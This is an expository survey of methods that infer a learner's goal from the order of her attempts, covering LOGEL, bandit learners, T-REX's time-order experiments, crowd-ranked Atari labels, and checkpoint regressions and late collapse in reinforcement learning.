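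The end of the record has extra influence in these larger tasks. Fitting the common reward function from scratch led to solutions that failed in unfamiliar states, so the fitting started from a reward function that copies the learner's last observed attempt, giving higher rewards to actions that were more likely in that attempt. This initial fitting took 3,000 steps, while fitting to the whole sequence of improvements took only 1,000. The observer's own policy also started as a copy of the last attempt. In the grid world, the method did not need this starting point. If Alice's record ended on a tired evening, Bob would start by assuming that she was aiming for tired play, and then have to correct that assumption. The experiments do not show how well he could do so, because every record ended with the learner near her best so far.

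### Following the gradient

Because learners have setbacks, Ramponi and colleagues drop the assumption of constant improvement. Their method, LOGEL, instead assumes that the learner adjusts her policy along the gradient, the direction in which her expected return rises fastest. Such a learner can still get worse, for instance by taking too large a step and overshooting.

Let $\theta_t$ stand for the adjustable numbers (parameters) that determine the learner's policy at stage $t$, and $\Delta_t=\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t$ for the change from one stage to the next. The reward function is a weighted sum of features with weights $w$. A matrix $G_t$ records how the expected total of each feature responds to each parameter, so that $G_tw$ is the gradient. LOGEL looks for the weights and step sizes that best explain the changes:

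$$\min_{w,\;\eta_t\ge\epsilon}\;\sum_t\big\|\Delta_t-\eta_t\,G_t\,w\big\|^2$$

The observer estimates the parameters by imitating the attempts from each stage and estimates $G_t$ from the same attempts. He then alternates between two calculations, each of which has an exact solution. With the weights fixed and $g_t=G_tw$, the best step sizes are

$$\hat\eta_t=\max\left(\epsilon,\;\frac{g_t\cdot\Delta_t}{g_t\cdot g_t}\right)$$

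and with the step sizes fixed, the best weights are

$$\hat w=\Big(\sum_t\eta_t^2\,G_t^{\top}G_t\Big)^{-1}\sum_t\eta_t\,G_t^{\top}\Delta_t$$

The lower bound $\epsilon$, a small positive number, limits the effect of setbacks. If the learner moves against the gradient, $g_t\cdot\Delta_t$ is negative and the step size becomes $\epsilon$. That step then adds almost nothing to the formula for the weights, because its contribution is proportional to $\epsilon$ in one sum and $\epsilon^2$ in the other.

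For example, suppose Alice's policy has two parameters, one for careful play and one for tapping the table, and each controls its feature directly, so $G_t$ drops out. In three steps she gains 1 in care, and in a fourth she loses 1 in care and gains 1 in tapping. Bob's current weights are 1 for care and 0 for tapping. The three gains each get a step size of 1. The fourth step would get −1, but the lower bound $\epsilon$ raises it to 0.01. The new weights are 0.997 and 0.003, an error of 0.2 degrees. If Bob had assumed equal step sizes for all four steps, the weights would have been 0.5 and 0.25, an error of 27 degrees.

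The bound works less well against large setbacks, because LOGEL minimises squared error. Suppose Alice makes three gains of 1 in care and then one loss of 2. The correct explanation, that she wants to play carefully, leaves the loss unexplained and has a squared error of about 4. The opposite explanation, that she wants to play carelessly, leaves the three gains unexplained but fits better, because its squared error is only about 3.

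LOGEL does not protect against habits either. In the plateau example of the previous section, quality rose in three steps and tapping rose in the next four. If each parameter again controls one feature, weights on quality alone leave an error of 4 and weights on tapping alone leave an error of 3, so the best fit puts all the weight on tapping. That is 90 degrees off, compared with 56 for the first step of time order. The example violates LOGEL's assumption, because a learner who followed the gradient of quality would never have picked up the habit, but a human learner might violate it in the same way.

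The published paper claims that a violation of constant improvement does not affect LOGEL. The preprint claims only that LOGEL is "less affected", which fits these examples better.

In Ramponi and colleagues' experiments, LOGEL did better than the method of Jacq and colleagues. One experiment used a grid world of five regions with different rewards and four learners, three of which did not explicitly follow a policy gradient. Over 20 runs, LOGEL recovered the reward weights of all four. The earlier method failed with the policy-gradient learner, and for Q-learning and soft value iteration it needed data from more learning steps than LOGEL did. On the simulated robots, over ten runs, LOGEL found a good reward function for both Reacher and Hopper, although the observer learned more slowly from it on Reacher. The earlier method failed again on Hopper.

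The robot comparison does not isolate the effect of the improvement assumption. For Hopper, LOGEL only had to learn weights for two given features, distance moved and effort spent, while the earlier method had to learn a reward function with a neural network. Also, both observers were given only updates 10 to 20 because the earlier updates were too noisy.

Part of the theoretical error bound shrinks as the observer sees more learning steps, but the rest shrinks only with more attempts per step, so a longer record cannot make up for poor estimates at each step. In the grid world, this second part did not noticeably affect the recovered weights.

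### What a rejected option reveals

Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, treat exploratory attempts as the main source of information, although these look like errors to an observer who expects steady improvement. They study bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among a few options that give random rewards with unknown averages. The learner sees the rewards, but the observer sees only the choices. The observer wants to know how much worse each option is than the best one.

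One of their learners tries all remaining options in turn and drops an option once its average falls too far below the leader's for chance to explain. The gap she requires shrinks as evidence accumulates, on a schedule that the observer knows. When she drops an option, its measured gap has just crossed that threshold, so the threshold at the last try is a good estimate of the gap. With the standard schedule, the estimate for an option she tried $m$ times in a record of $T$ choices is

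$$\hat\Delta=2\sqrt{\frac{2\ln T}{m}}$$

An option that lasts four times as long before the learner drops it is half as far below the best option. In a record of 10,000 choices, one dropped after 100 tries is about 0.86 worse than the best, and one that lasted 400 tries is about 0.43 worse.

The other learner always picks the option that could still plausibly be the best, so she keeps trying inferior options now and then for as long as she plays. For this learner, the observer uses the last time she tried an option before returning to her favourite. Ranking by time order would credit a poor option for appearing late in the record, but this observer expects occasional late tests.

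Time order also gives a lower weight to options that disappear from the record earlier. This is roughly right for these learners, who keep testing an option as long as it might be the best. It fails for a learner who fixes her exploration in advance. Guo and colleagues give the example of one who chooses at random for a set period, about $T^{2/3}$ of $T$ choices, and then sticks with whatever did best. Her average shortfall still shrinks to zero, but the times at which she drops the other options don't depend on their value, so the observer can learn only which option did best.

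Even when the timing is informative, the learner's exploration limits what an observer can find out. For any bandit problem in a broad class there is a second one such that, in at least one of the two, the expected error for an inferior option $i$ is at least

$$\frac{1}{16}\min\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[n_i]}},\,1\right)$$

where $\mathbb{E}[n_i]$ is the expected number of times the learner tries it. Their estimates come within a logarithmic factor of this rate, which is also the rate for someone who sees the rewards and averages them. The better the learner, the less she reveals. In simulations with two options, the squared error fell roughly in inverse proportion to her regret, her total shortfall. An efficient learner tries an inferior option only about $\ln T$ times, so halving the bound means quadrupling $\ln T$, for example by going from a thousand choices to a trillion.

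The observer also has to know the learner's algorithm. If he knows its form but not its constants, he can recover the gaps up to a common scale, so he can still tell that one option is twice as bad as another. If he knows only that she is efficient, he can rank the options by how often she chose them, without using the order of her choices. But converting these counts into gaps with a generic formula leaves an error that never disappears. Guo and colleagues leave learners who, like people, choose partly at random to future work.

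Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, take up such learners. They give up on the true rewards and try to recover what the learner believes about them at each stage. Their model learner chooses option $a$ with probability

$$q_a=v\left(\frac{\mu_a-\kappa}{\sigma_a}\right)$$

where $\mu_a$ is her estimate of its average reward, $\sigma_a$ is her uncertainty about it, $\kappa$ makes the probabilities add up to 1, and $v$ is a known rising curve. The observer can work out $\sigma_a$ from the number of times she has tried each option, if he knows her initial uncertainty and how noisy the rewards are. Inverting $v$ gives $\mu_a=\kappa+\sigma_a v^{-1}(q_a)$, and comparing two options removes $\kappa$.

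This works while she is undecided but fails once she has settled. If $v$ is the cumulative normal curve, mistaking a probability of 40 per cent for 41 per cent shifts the observer's estimate of her belief by 0.03 of her uncertainty, while mistaking 0.1 per cent for 1.1 per cent shifts it by 0.8. Petriconi and colleagues therefore use only moments when both the chosen option and her eventual favourite are reasonably likely. In their simulations, the share of such moments fell towards zero as the learners settled. The observer also needs good estimates of her probabilities at each stage, which he can get by counting her choices if she makes many between updates.

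An observer that infers a learner's beliefs can make sense of behaviour that would distort a ranking by time order. If Alice wrongly concludes that a good opening is bad and stops playing it, ranking by time order places the opening too low. The observer correctly infers that she thinks the opening is bad, but cannot tell from this whether she is right.

### Counting choices without their order

All these observers rely on a fairly exact account of how the learner updates. Abdel Sadek and colleagues consider an observer who knows only that she is a no-regret learner, meaning that her average shortfall shrinks towards zero. To follow her best action, he can copy her. At every step he predicts a reward of 1 for the action she took last and 0 for all others. His recommendation is always one step behind her, so his total shortfall is at most hers plus 1. The extra 1 covers his first guess, which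 he makes before seeing her act.

This guarantee covers the total, so any single copy can still be bad. A learner who errs at every square-numbered try would mislead the observer right after the hundredth. If the observer must give one answer at the end, the suggested answer is the action he predicted most often. The guarantee then weakens by a factor equal to the number of actions, and the answer no longer depends on the order of the record.

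He still cannot recover how the other actions compare, and the proof with the learner who always takes the same action also shows how large his error must be. With $m$ actions, the two reward functions that explain her equally well are $R_1=(1/m,\dots,1/m)$ and $R_2=(1,0,\dots,0)$, and the observer must give the same estimate $\hat R$ in both cases. The larger of two distances is at least their average, and a detour through $\hat R$ cannot be shorter than the direct path from $R_1$ to $R_2$, so

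$$\max\big(\|\hat R-R_1\|,\|\hat R-R_2\|\big)\;\ge\;\tfrac12\big(\|\hat R-R_1\|+\|\hat R-R_2\|\big)\;\ge\;\tfrac12\|R_1-R_2\|$$

With four actions, the right-hand side is 0.43. In one of the two cases, the error averaged over steps is at least this large, however long the record gets.

More is possible with their other learner, whose estimates of the rewards converge to the truth. This Boltzmann learner chooses actions with probabilities proportional to $e^{\beta \hat r(a)}$, where $\hat r(a)$ is her current estimate and $\beta$ measures how consistently she prefers better actions. She gives every action some chance, and a slightly worse one a better chance than a much worse one. If $p(a)$ is the share of all her choices so far that went to action $a$, the conversion from frequencies to rewards mentioned earlier is

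$$\hat R(a)=\frac1\beta\left(\ln p(a)-\frac1m\sum_{a'}\ln p(a')\right)$$

This version assumes that the rewards sum to zero. Apart from a constant, it is the formula that the theorem of Jacq and colleagues gives for a single choice, with the whole record in place of the latest policy. Since $p(a)$ is only a count, shuffling the record does not change the result.

Counting and time order give different results if Alice makes 1,000 choices among three openings, A, B and C. When she has settled, she plays them 60, 30 and 10 per cent of the time, which with $\beta=1$ corresponds to rewards of 0.83, 0.14 and −0.96. When she explores, she plays each equally often. The table gives the first-step sums from time order and the estimates from counting.

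| Record | Time order (A, B, C) | Counting (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|
| Settled throughout | 0, 0, 0 | 0.83, 0.14, −0.96 |
| 100 exploratory choices, then 900 settled | 24,000, −3,000, −21,000 | 0.72, 0.09, −0.81 |
| 900 settled choices, then 100 exploratory | −24,000, 3,000, 21,000 | 0.72, 0.09, −0.81 |
| 900 exploratory choices, then 100 settled | 24,000, −3,000, −21,000 | 0.08, −0.01, −0.07 |

Time order depends only on changes in how often she plays each opening, so stable preferences give it no information, and a late spell of exploration reverses its conclusion. Counting depends only on overall frequencies, so the length of her exploration affects the result but its timing does not. In the last row, counting still ranks the openings correctly, but the gap between best and worst shrinks from 1.79 to 0.15 because the settled choices make up only a tenth of the record.

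## Experiments that rank a machine learner's attempts by timestamp

Ranking a learner's attempts by timestamp uses only their order, which counting the learner's choices ignores. Brown and colleagues tried this ranking in 2019, in the paper that introduced T-REX. The test takes up only two paragraphs, a graph and one row of a table, but it seems to be the most direct test of the assumption that later attempts are better.

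### Three simulated robots

The learners were the simulated robots Hopper, Ant and the two-legged HalfCheetah. Their goal was to move forward as fast as possible without falling. Brown and colleagues trained each robot on its true reward with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy. They saved the policy after every fifth of 500 updates and recorded one attempt of 1,000 steps with each saved policy, for a total of 100 attempts per robot. They kept only the worst attempts, grouped into overlapping sets of increasing size that they call stages.

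The fitting used 5,000 random pairs of 50-step clips, and each clip took the rank of its attempt. Nine attempts make 36 pairs, so each pair of attempts supplied an average of about 139 clip pairs. If two attempts were ranked in the wrong order, all of their clip pairs were mislabeled. Clips could start anywhere in an attempt, so the fit did not rely on the order of moments within it, unlike the fit for most of the Atari games.

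Five neural networks learned from different samples of clips, and a new PPO agent received the average of their outputs as its reward, along with the simulator's standard penalty on effort. An agent trained on that penalty alone did not move forward, so the forward movement had to come from the learned reward. The time-order test used the same attempts but ranked them by the order in which PPO had produced them instead of by true return.

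The table gives the distance travelled, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Robot and stage | Attempts | Best attempt | True order | Time order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah 1 | 9 | 12.52 (1.04) | 46.90 (1.89) | 51.39 (4.52) |
| HalfCheetah 2 | 12 | 44.98 (0.60) | 61.56 (10.96) | 54.90 (2.29) |
| HalfCheetah 3 | 24 | 89.87 (8.15) | 143.40 (3.84) | 154.67 (57.43) |
| Hopper 1 | 9 | 3.70 (0.01) | 15.13 (3.21) | 10.66 (3.76) |
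| Hopper 2 | 12 | 5.40 (0.12) | 10.10 (1.68) | 11.41 (0.56) |
| Hopper 3 | 18 | 7.95 (1.64) | 15.80 (0.37) | 11.17 (0.60) |
| Ant 1 | 12 | 1.56 (1.28) | 4.93 (2.86) | 5.55 (5.86) |
| Ant 2 | 40 | 54.64 (22.09) | 7.34 (2.50) | 1.28 (0.28) |

In seven of the eight rows, the agent trained on time order went further than the best attempt in the record. It went further than the agent trained on the true order in four rows and less far in the other four. Brown and colleagues call the two rankings comparable on most stages, which is fair, though the spreads leave considerable doubt. Each average covers 25 trials, but from only five trained agents, with five trials each. If the spreads mainly reflect differences between agents, the gap in the first Hopper row is about two standard errors, which is weak evidence when there are eight comparisons.

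In the third HalfCheetah row, time order has the higher average but 15 times the spread. Four agents that ran 183 and a fifth that ran only 40 would produce about time order's average and spread. The reward function from time order may therefore have been as good as the other one on average but much less dependable.

Ranking by time order does clearly worse in two comparisons, Hopper with 18 attempts and Ant with 40, which are the largest sets for those robots. This might be because a longer record gives a learner more chances to stop improving or get worse, but two cases are too few to tell, and HalfCheetah does not fit the pattern. On Hopper, the observer also gained almost nothing from longer records with better attempts. Its agents travelled about 11 in every stage, while an agent trained on the true reward reached 15.94.

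The Ant results in the table should be interpreted with caution. In the larger set, the agent trained on time order covered 2 per cent of the distance of the best attempt, but the agent trained on the true order covered only 13 per cent. Even with correct labels, the learned reward function for Ant correlated only weakly with the true one, so wrong labels cannot fully explain the poor result. In the smaller set, the agent trained on time order travelled more than three times as far as the best attempt. But both the attempts and this agent had barely moved compared with an agent trained on the true reward, which travelled 182.23.

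Brown and colleagues also write that time order beat two imitation methods everywhere except on the larger Ant set, but their table contains another exception. On Hopper with 18 attempts, GAIL, a method that trains an agent to behave like the demonstrations, reached 12.63 and time order reached 11.17. The difference is small relative to GAIL's spread of 3.66, but the claim is still slightly too strong.

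Distance is also an indirect measure of the inferred goal. The HalfCheetah learner crawled at first and later tried to walk upright, so both its posture and its speed changed over time. An observer could reward the change in posture, the change in speed or both, and still produce an agent that travels a long way.

### What the observer needed besides dates

Brown and colleagues selected the attempts by score before putting them in date order. An observer like Bob, who has no scores, could not have made this selection, and it can distort the test in either direction.

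Suppose a learner's ten attempts have the returns 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 2.5 and 9, in date order. The ninth attempt is a relapse that puts six of the 45 pairs (13 per cent) in the wrong order. The five worst attempts, in date order, are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 2.5. The relapse now comes last, where it has the most influence, and two of the ten pairs (20 per cent) are in the wrong order. If the learner had instead reached 6 and stayed there, choosing the worst five would have removed the plateau. Selecting the worst attempts therefore excludes late plateaus but can give more weight to severe late relapses.

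The paper does not report how often date order ranked a pair of attempts wrongly, so it is unclear how much either effect mattered. The error rate could have been 2 per cent or 20. T-REX may have done well on HalfCheetah because the ranking was good, so those results do not show that it tolerates a bad one.

The learner was also in an early and probably favourable part of its training, with plenty of room to improve. Its best attempt in the largest set travelled 45 per cent as far as an agent fully trained on the true reward for HalfCheetah, 50 per cent for Hopper and 30 per cent for Ant. The records could contain plateaus and regressions, but PPO has no fatigue and explores by randomising single actions rather than by using whole attempts as experiments. The paper describes one training run per robot, so the spreads show how much the new agents varied, and another learner's record might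 have given a different result.

The paper's Atari experiments rank attempts by true score. In Enduro, PPO scored nothing for its first 3,000 updates, and Brown and colleagues began recording attempts only at update 3,100. If they had saved an attempt every 50 updates from the start, they would have had about 60 attempts with a score of zero. Ranking these by time would have treated the later attempt as better in all 1,770 tied pairs. The experimenters could leave these attempts out because they knew the score.

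### Swapped neighbours and a relapse

Brown and colleagues tested T-REX by swapping neighbours in a ranked list of the nine worst Hopper attempts. In this test, T-REX tolerated about 15 per cent wrong pairs, or five or six of 36. Performance, averaged over nine runs at each noise level, declined gradually as the errors increased.

This limit does not carry over directly to time order, because a swap of neighbours is the smallest error a ranking can contain. It reverses only one pair, and no other attempt falls between those two in quality. A relapse puts one attempt after many better ones, some of them much better. Suppose nine attempts have qualities from 1 to 9. The first step of fitting multiplies each quality by −8, −6 and so on up to 8, according to the attempt's place in the ranking, and adds the results. Each wrong pair lowers this sum by twice the difference in quality between its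 two attempts. The last column shows the corresponding sum for a feature that appears only in the attempt of quality 5, such as lying on the ground.

| Ranking of the attempts by quality | Wrong pairs | Sum for quality | Sum for the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 0 | 120 | 0 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3, 6, 5, 8, 7, 9 | 4 | 112 | 2 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 8, 9, 5 | 4 | 100 | 8 |

Both faulty rankings have an error rate of 11 per cent. The four swaps reduce the sum for quality by 8 and hardly affect the feature, while the relapse reduces that sum by 20 and gives the feature four times as much credit as the swaps do. Random swaps also vary between runs, whereas a learner who tends to fall over towards the end of practice would favour the same feature every time.

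A later test found a much higher tolerance for noise. *A Ranking Game for Imitation Learning* (2022) flips the labels of randomly chosen pairs of clips, and its method still learned near-expert behaviour in a simulated task called Door with up to 60 per cent of the labels flipped. At 60 per cent, most labels are wrong, and a reward function fitted to them alone would on average point away from the goal, so the success must have come from something else. The method had also observed an expert, and the paper suggests that the preferences only shape the reward function and do not change the fact that the expert is optimal. Bob has no expert to watch, and T-REX, which used only ranked suboptimal attempts, could not solve that paper's manipulation tasks with any number of preferences tried.

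### Rankings by crowd workers

In the Atari games, the errors came from the online workers who compared videos of the attempts. Brown and colleagues dropped pairs without a clear majority and pairs where "Not Sure" won, which left 54 to 59 of the 66 pairs per game. The scores below are 30-trial averages for the best of three trained agents.

| Game | Correct labels | Best attempt | Crowd ranking | True ranking |
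|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enduro | 58.6% | 84 | 0.03 | 586.8 |
| Beam Rider | 63.0% | 1,332 | 3,457.2 | 3,335.7 |
| Q*bert | 75.9% | 800 | 66,082 | 32,345.8 |
| Hero | 77.6% | 13,235 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Pong | 79.6% | −6 | −13.0 | −2.0 |
| Seaquest | 80.4% | 600 | 655.3 | 747.3 |
| Space Invaders | 84.7% | 600 | 1,005.3 | 1,032.5 |
| Breakout | 88.1% | 32 | 253.2 | 221.3 |

The agents beat the best attempt in five of the eight games, and label accuracy does not distinguish these five from the other three. The workers were almost equally accurate in Beam Rider (34 pairs right, 20 wrong) and Enduro (34 right, 24 wrong). Yet the Beam Rider agent did as well as it did with the true ranking, while the Enduro agent scored practically nothing. The Pong agent failed even though its labels were far more accurate than those for Beam Rider.

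The games themselves partly explain the results. Short clips did not work for Enduro even with true rankings, so Brown and colleagues trained its reward function on shortened versions of whole attempts, which makes Enduro a different test. Enduro's labels were also only slightly better than guesses, which would have got 29 of the 58 pairs right on average. Hero failed with true rankings too, so label errors did not cause its failure. In Pong, the reward function learned from true rankings already had the weakness of rewarding longer games without a clear win or loss, and the wrong labels may have made this worse.

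A high score does not necessarily mean that the observer has found the goal, as the Q*bert results show. The crowd ranking had a quarter of its labels wrong but led to twice the score of the true ranking. Even the reward function learned from the true ranking predicted the game's score poorly for new attempts. The agent trained on that function had learned to lure an enemy called Coily off the edge of the board, a repeatable trick that appeared in none of the recorded attempts.

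Brown and colleagues regard the workers' labels as a worst case, because the workers had not played the games and some may have clicked at random. The labels may be a mild case for judging time order, because random clicks produce scattered errors and the errors in time order may not be scattered. Brown and colleagues do not report how accurate time order would have been in these games.

### Later uses of the order of attempts

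Later work on reward learning has mostly continued to rely on scores. The closest to the 2019 test is *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025), which also takes its demonstrations from the training runs of reinforcement learning agents. It uses timestamps to select the latest attempts and true reward to rank them, the reverse of what Brown and colleagues did. *TROFI* (2025) starts with a given ranking of part of a data set, fits a reward function to it as T-REX does, and uses that function to score the rest of the data. The ranking could come from timestamps, with the same risks.

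*Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) avoids rankings and instead infers from mixed data how expert different demonstrators are. It objects that T-REX fits a reward function once and then optimises an agent against it, although the agent may reach states absent from the demonstrations. This problem is likely to be serious when attempts are ranked by time, because an observer who stops watching a learner early has not seen good performance.

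The order of practice matters more in research on in-context reinforcement learning, where a neural network adapts to a new task from the record of its own attempts, without any change to its parameters. Algorithm Distillation, introduced by Laskin and colleagues in 2022, trains the network on whole learning histories in chronological order. The network learns to improve by predicting what the learner did next. The histories include rewards, so the network does not have to infer a goal, but like Bob it depends on histories that get better over time.

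Histories with low returns or setbacks seem to harm this kind of training. In *Filtering Learning Histories Enhances In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recorded 100 PPO learners in each training environment. They scored each history for improvement and stability, and were more likely to keep a history if the weighted sum of its two scores was higher. Filtering improved the results of all three methods they tried, including Algorithm Distillation, and the gain on one robot task, Reach-Wall, was more than 141 per cent.

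However, their improvement score combines the average return with the difference between the highest and lowest returns, and neither depends on the order. Returns of 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and returns of 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 both score 0.75 if the maximum is 4. Only the stability score, which falls as the average drop gets larger, differs between them. It is 1 for the first history and 0.75 for the second. The gain may therefore come largely from removing learners with low returns rather than learners who got worse. The filter also needs the true returns, so an observer who has only dates could not apply it.

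Tarasov, Nikulin and colleagues (2025), in *Yes, Q-learning Helps Offline In-Context RL*, split their data by date into equal thirds and treated "early", "mid" and "late" as levels of expertise. This is coarser than ranking single attempts by time, but probably safer, because one bad attempt has little effect on the average of a third. They also tested the network on a random set of attempts instead of a learning history. Methods designed for fixed data sets generally handled the lack of order better than methods without such safeguards.

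*In-context Exploration-Exploitation for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) constructs an artificial date order as a baseline. It sorts unrelated attempts by how randomly the policy behind them behaved, most random first, so that the sequence resembles the record of an improving learner.

*Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) applies a similar idea to language models that generate and score their own training answers. It takes rejected answers from an earlier version of the model and preferred answers from a later one. Changing only the source of the rejected answers brought large gains over the ordinary procedure, and the paper considers this the more important of the two changes. As the model improves, nearly all its new answers score highly, so only the old ones provide a clear contrast. This agrees with the expectation that comparisons between distant stages are the most reliable.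 But the procedure still uses a judge, and it aims to improve the model, not to discover an unknown goal.

Methods that order the frames of a single expert attempt, such as *Rank2Reward* (2024) and *Rank-Then-Act* (2026), rely on progress within the attempt and do not test whether later attempts are better. They can still have trouble with setbacks. *Rank-Then-Act* tested its reward on videos spliced to run forwards and backwards. The reward kept rising through the repeated part when it compared frames within one second, but stopped rising or fell when it compared them over three to five seconds.

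### Attempts by people

No published experiment seems to rank a person's attempts by date and fit a reward function to the ranking. In one test, Brown and colleagues trained T-REX on recordings of novices playing five Atari games, but they ranked the recordings by true score and removed attempts with equal scores. T-REX far outperformed the best novice in Q*bert (6,869 against 875), Space Invaders (1,092 against 470) and Video Pinball (20,000 against 4,210). It scored 551 against the best novice's 1,360 in Ms Pacman, and zero in Montezuma's Revenge. T-REX can thus learn from novices' play if someone ranks the attempts correctly, at least in simpler games.

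*Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning* (2023) uses the order of human practice to model learning, not to rank attempts. It describes how to fit a model to people's first trials at controlling an unfamiliar robot, representing how their understanding of the robot changes from one moment to the next. The model must account for the sequence of actions, but the fitting does not require later trials to be better.

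Suitable records for a human test do exist. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team, 2026) describes six people who controlled robots remotely for five to seven weeks. They began at about 180 to 400 successfully handled items an hour and ended at 790 to 1,030, at least doubling their initial rate. An observer who compared each operator's first week with the last would probably rank the two correctly, but hourly averages do not show how often one attempt was worse than the one before. Novices also tended to move one part of the robot at a time, while experienced operators more often moved several at once. An observer who ranked by date might therefore infer that moving several parts at once was a goal in itself.

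## Training records: how often a machine learner's later policy is worse

Brown and colleagues used the true scores to choose which attempts to rank, and took them from an early, favourable part of training. An observer who records a whole run has no true scores to choose by. However, researchers usually log a machine learner's return at regular intervals, so anyone with the log can check how often a later policy is worse. Published studies do not seem to report the pairwise error rate over whole runs, but they do measure drops between checkpoints (saved stages of the policy), differences between attempts by one policy, and collapses late in training.

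### Drops between checkpoints

Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, trained five algorithms on seven simulated control tasks, with 30 runs per combination, and evaluated each learner after every 1,000 of two million steps. They also analysed logs of four algorithms that play Atari games, covering 60 games with five runs each. One of their measures averages the worst drops from one evaluation to the next. Another does the same for the drawdown, which is how far performance lies below its highest earlier value:

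$$D_k=\max_{i<k}R_i-R_k$$

If $D_k$ is never positive, time order ranks no pair wrongly, and every positive $D_k$ means at least one wrong pair. But the size of a drawdown does not determine the error rate. Returns of 1, 2, 9 and 3 have a maximum drawdown of 6 and one wrong pair out of six. Returns of 5, 4.9, 4.8 and 4.7 have a maximum drawdown of only 0.3, yet all six pairs are wrong.

A third measure, dispersion across time, describes how much the changes between evaluations vary. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) still uses it and associates low values with smooth, steady improvement. But a learner that gets worse by the same amount every time also has a dispersion of zero, so an observer cannot use this measure to check whether later policies are better.

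Chan and colleagues rank algorithms rather than reporting the sizes of drops in performance. On the control tasks, SAC and TD3 had similar median performance, the best of the five algorithms, but SAC was more reliable on every measure taken during training. The researchers also ran each final policy 30 times, and both algorithms were relatively inconsistent across those attempts. So single attempts by the best-performing learners are not necessarily the easiest to rank.

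Averaging can remove much of this variation. Suppose the scores of two policies' attempts are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, and the later policy's mean score is half a standard deviation better. A single later attempt is then worse than a single earlier one 36 per cent of the time. If the observer compares averages over 30 attempts from each policy, the later average is worse about 3 per cent of the time.

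Averaging helps less when the policies barely differ. Chan and colleagues note that performance during training often clusters near the starting and final levels, with little in between. If each cluster contains 50 of 100 checkpoints and quality varies randomly within each cluster, ranking by time misorders about 25 per cent of pairs, although the learner has clearly improved. If the learner improves early, so that 80 checkpoints belong to the upper cluster, the figure rises to 34 per cent.

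Comparing more distant checkpoints should reduce the errors, but how quickly depends on whether setbacks last. Let $b$ be the average gain per checkpoint, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the random part, $k$ the distance between two checkpoints and $\Phi$ the cumulative normal curve. If performance fluctuates around a rising trend, the chance of ranking a pair wrongly is $\Phi(-kb/(\sqrt2\,\sigma))$. If the random changes accumulate instead, the chance is $\Phi(-\sqrt{k}\,b/\sigma)$. The table shows both for $b = \sigma/10$.

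| Distance in checkpoints | Fluctuations around a trend | Accumulating changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 46% |
| 10 | 24% | 38% |
| 50 | 0.02% | 24% |
| 100 | practically 0 | 16% |

Chan and colleagues conclude that their Atari runs look more like accumulating changes. Their evidence is mixed, because their statistical test rejected pure accumulation in 72 per cent of the runs. If they are right, though, ranking later checkpoints above earlier ones produces many errors even when the checkpoints are far apart.

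### A single update can ruin a good policy

Some drops are very sudden. In *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*, Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) took 600 policies from the training runs of three algorithms on a simulated ant, 200 per algorithm. They tried 1,000 different single updates on each policy, starting each time from that policy's original parameters, and measured the return after each update. The policies and the simulator were deterministic in these tests, so the differences in return came from the updates.

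For many policies, up to roughly 10 per cent of updates led to an unexpectedly poor return, defined as one below half of the most common return. Policies with similar average returns differed greatly in how often this happened. In one pair of policies for the one-legged Hopper, the more fragile policy used a curved gait that was sometimes faster but more prone to falls.

Rahn and colleagues compared successful and failing attempts from the same starting policy to see how the failures happen. The two usually collected reward at almost the same rate until the failing robot made a sudden misstep. A two-legged walker then fell, which ended the attempt, while HalfCheetah got stuck and only sometimes recovered. An observer that trains on short clips, as T-REX does, would therefore label many clips of good walking as bad.

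The 10 per cent figure is not directly an error rate, because real training makes only one of the 1,000 updates and the next may repair the damage. As a rough guide, if a tenth of all checkpoints fail at random, every failure is worse than every success, and the other checkpoints improve steadily, then time order is wrong whenever a failure follows a success, which happens in 9 per cent of pairs.

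Falls spread evenly through a record also contribute nothing on average to the weight on falling, because the first-step coefficients add up to zero. A judge who saw the scores would penalise falling heavily, but an observer who used only dates could learn only from the start of the record, where a beginner falls more often, that falling is bad.

These failures seem to be brief departures from one way of moving. Rahn and colleagues mixed the parameters of two policies in varying proportions and checked whether the mixtures still worked. Mixtures from the same run rarely failed, even when hundreds of thousands of updates separated the two policies, whereas mixtures from different runs often did. An observer could therefore reasonably average over neighbouring checkpoints. The learner can avoid fragile policies by rejecting updates that make bad outcomes worse. This reduced the share of failures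 within 40 updates, but it requires evaluating many possible updates by their true return.

Some learning algorithms produce more fragile policies than others. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) compares PPO, the algorithm behind Brown and colleagues' records, with methods that improve policies by random variation and selection. Policies from one of these methods, evolution strategies, tolerated parameter changes 2.2 to 5.7 times as large as PPO's did before they stopped performing the task, depending on how that failure is measured. Over the last five tasks of a sequence, 27 per cent of PPO's checkpoints did not count as solving their task, compared with 3 per cent of a genetic algorithm's. PPO may never have learned some of the tasks it failed, so the 27 per cent figure does not measure how often its policies got worse.

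### Late collapse

Averaging over neighbouring checkpoints cannot help if the learner permanently loses its ability. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained PPO on an unchanging task with a simulated ant, in 30 runs of 50 million steps each. Average performance rose for about three million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps the ant failed in every attempt. Chan and colleagues' control runs lasted two million steps, so they would have ended before such a collapse.

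To see how this affects time order, assume for simplicity that performance rises linearly until three million steps, falls linearly to its starting level at 20 million, and stays there. Assume also that the observer records attempts at equal intervals.

| Observer stops after | Pairs in the wrong order | Tied pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 million steps | 0% | 0% |
| 5 million steps | 19% | 0% |
| 10 million steps | 58% | 0% |
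| 50 million steps | 62% | 36% |

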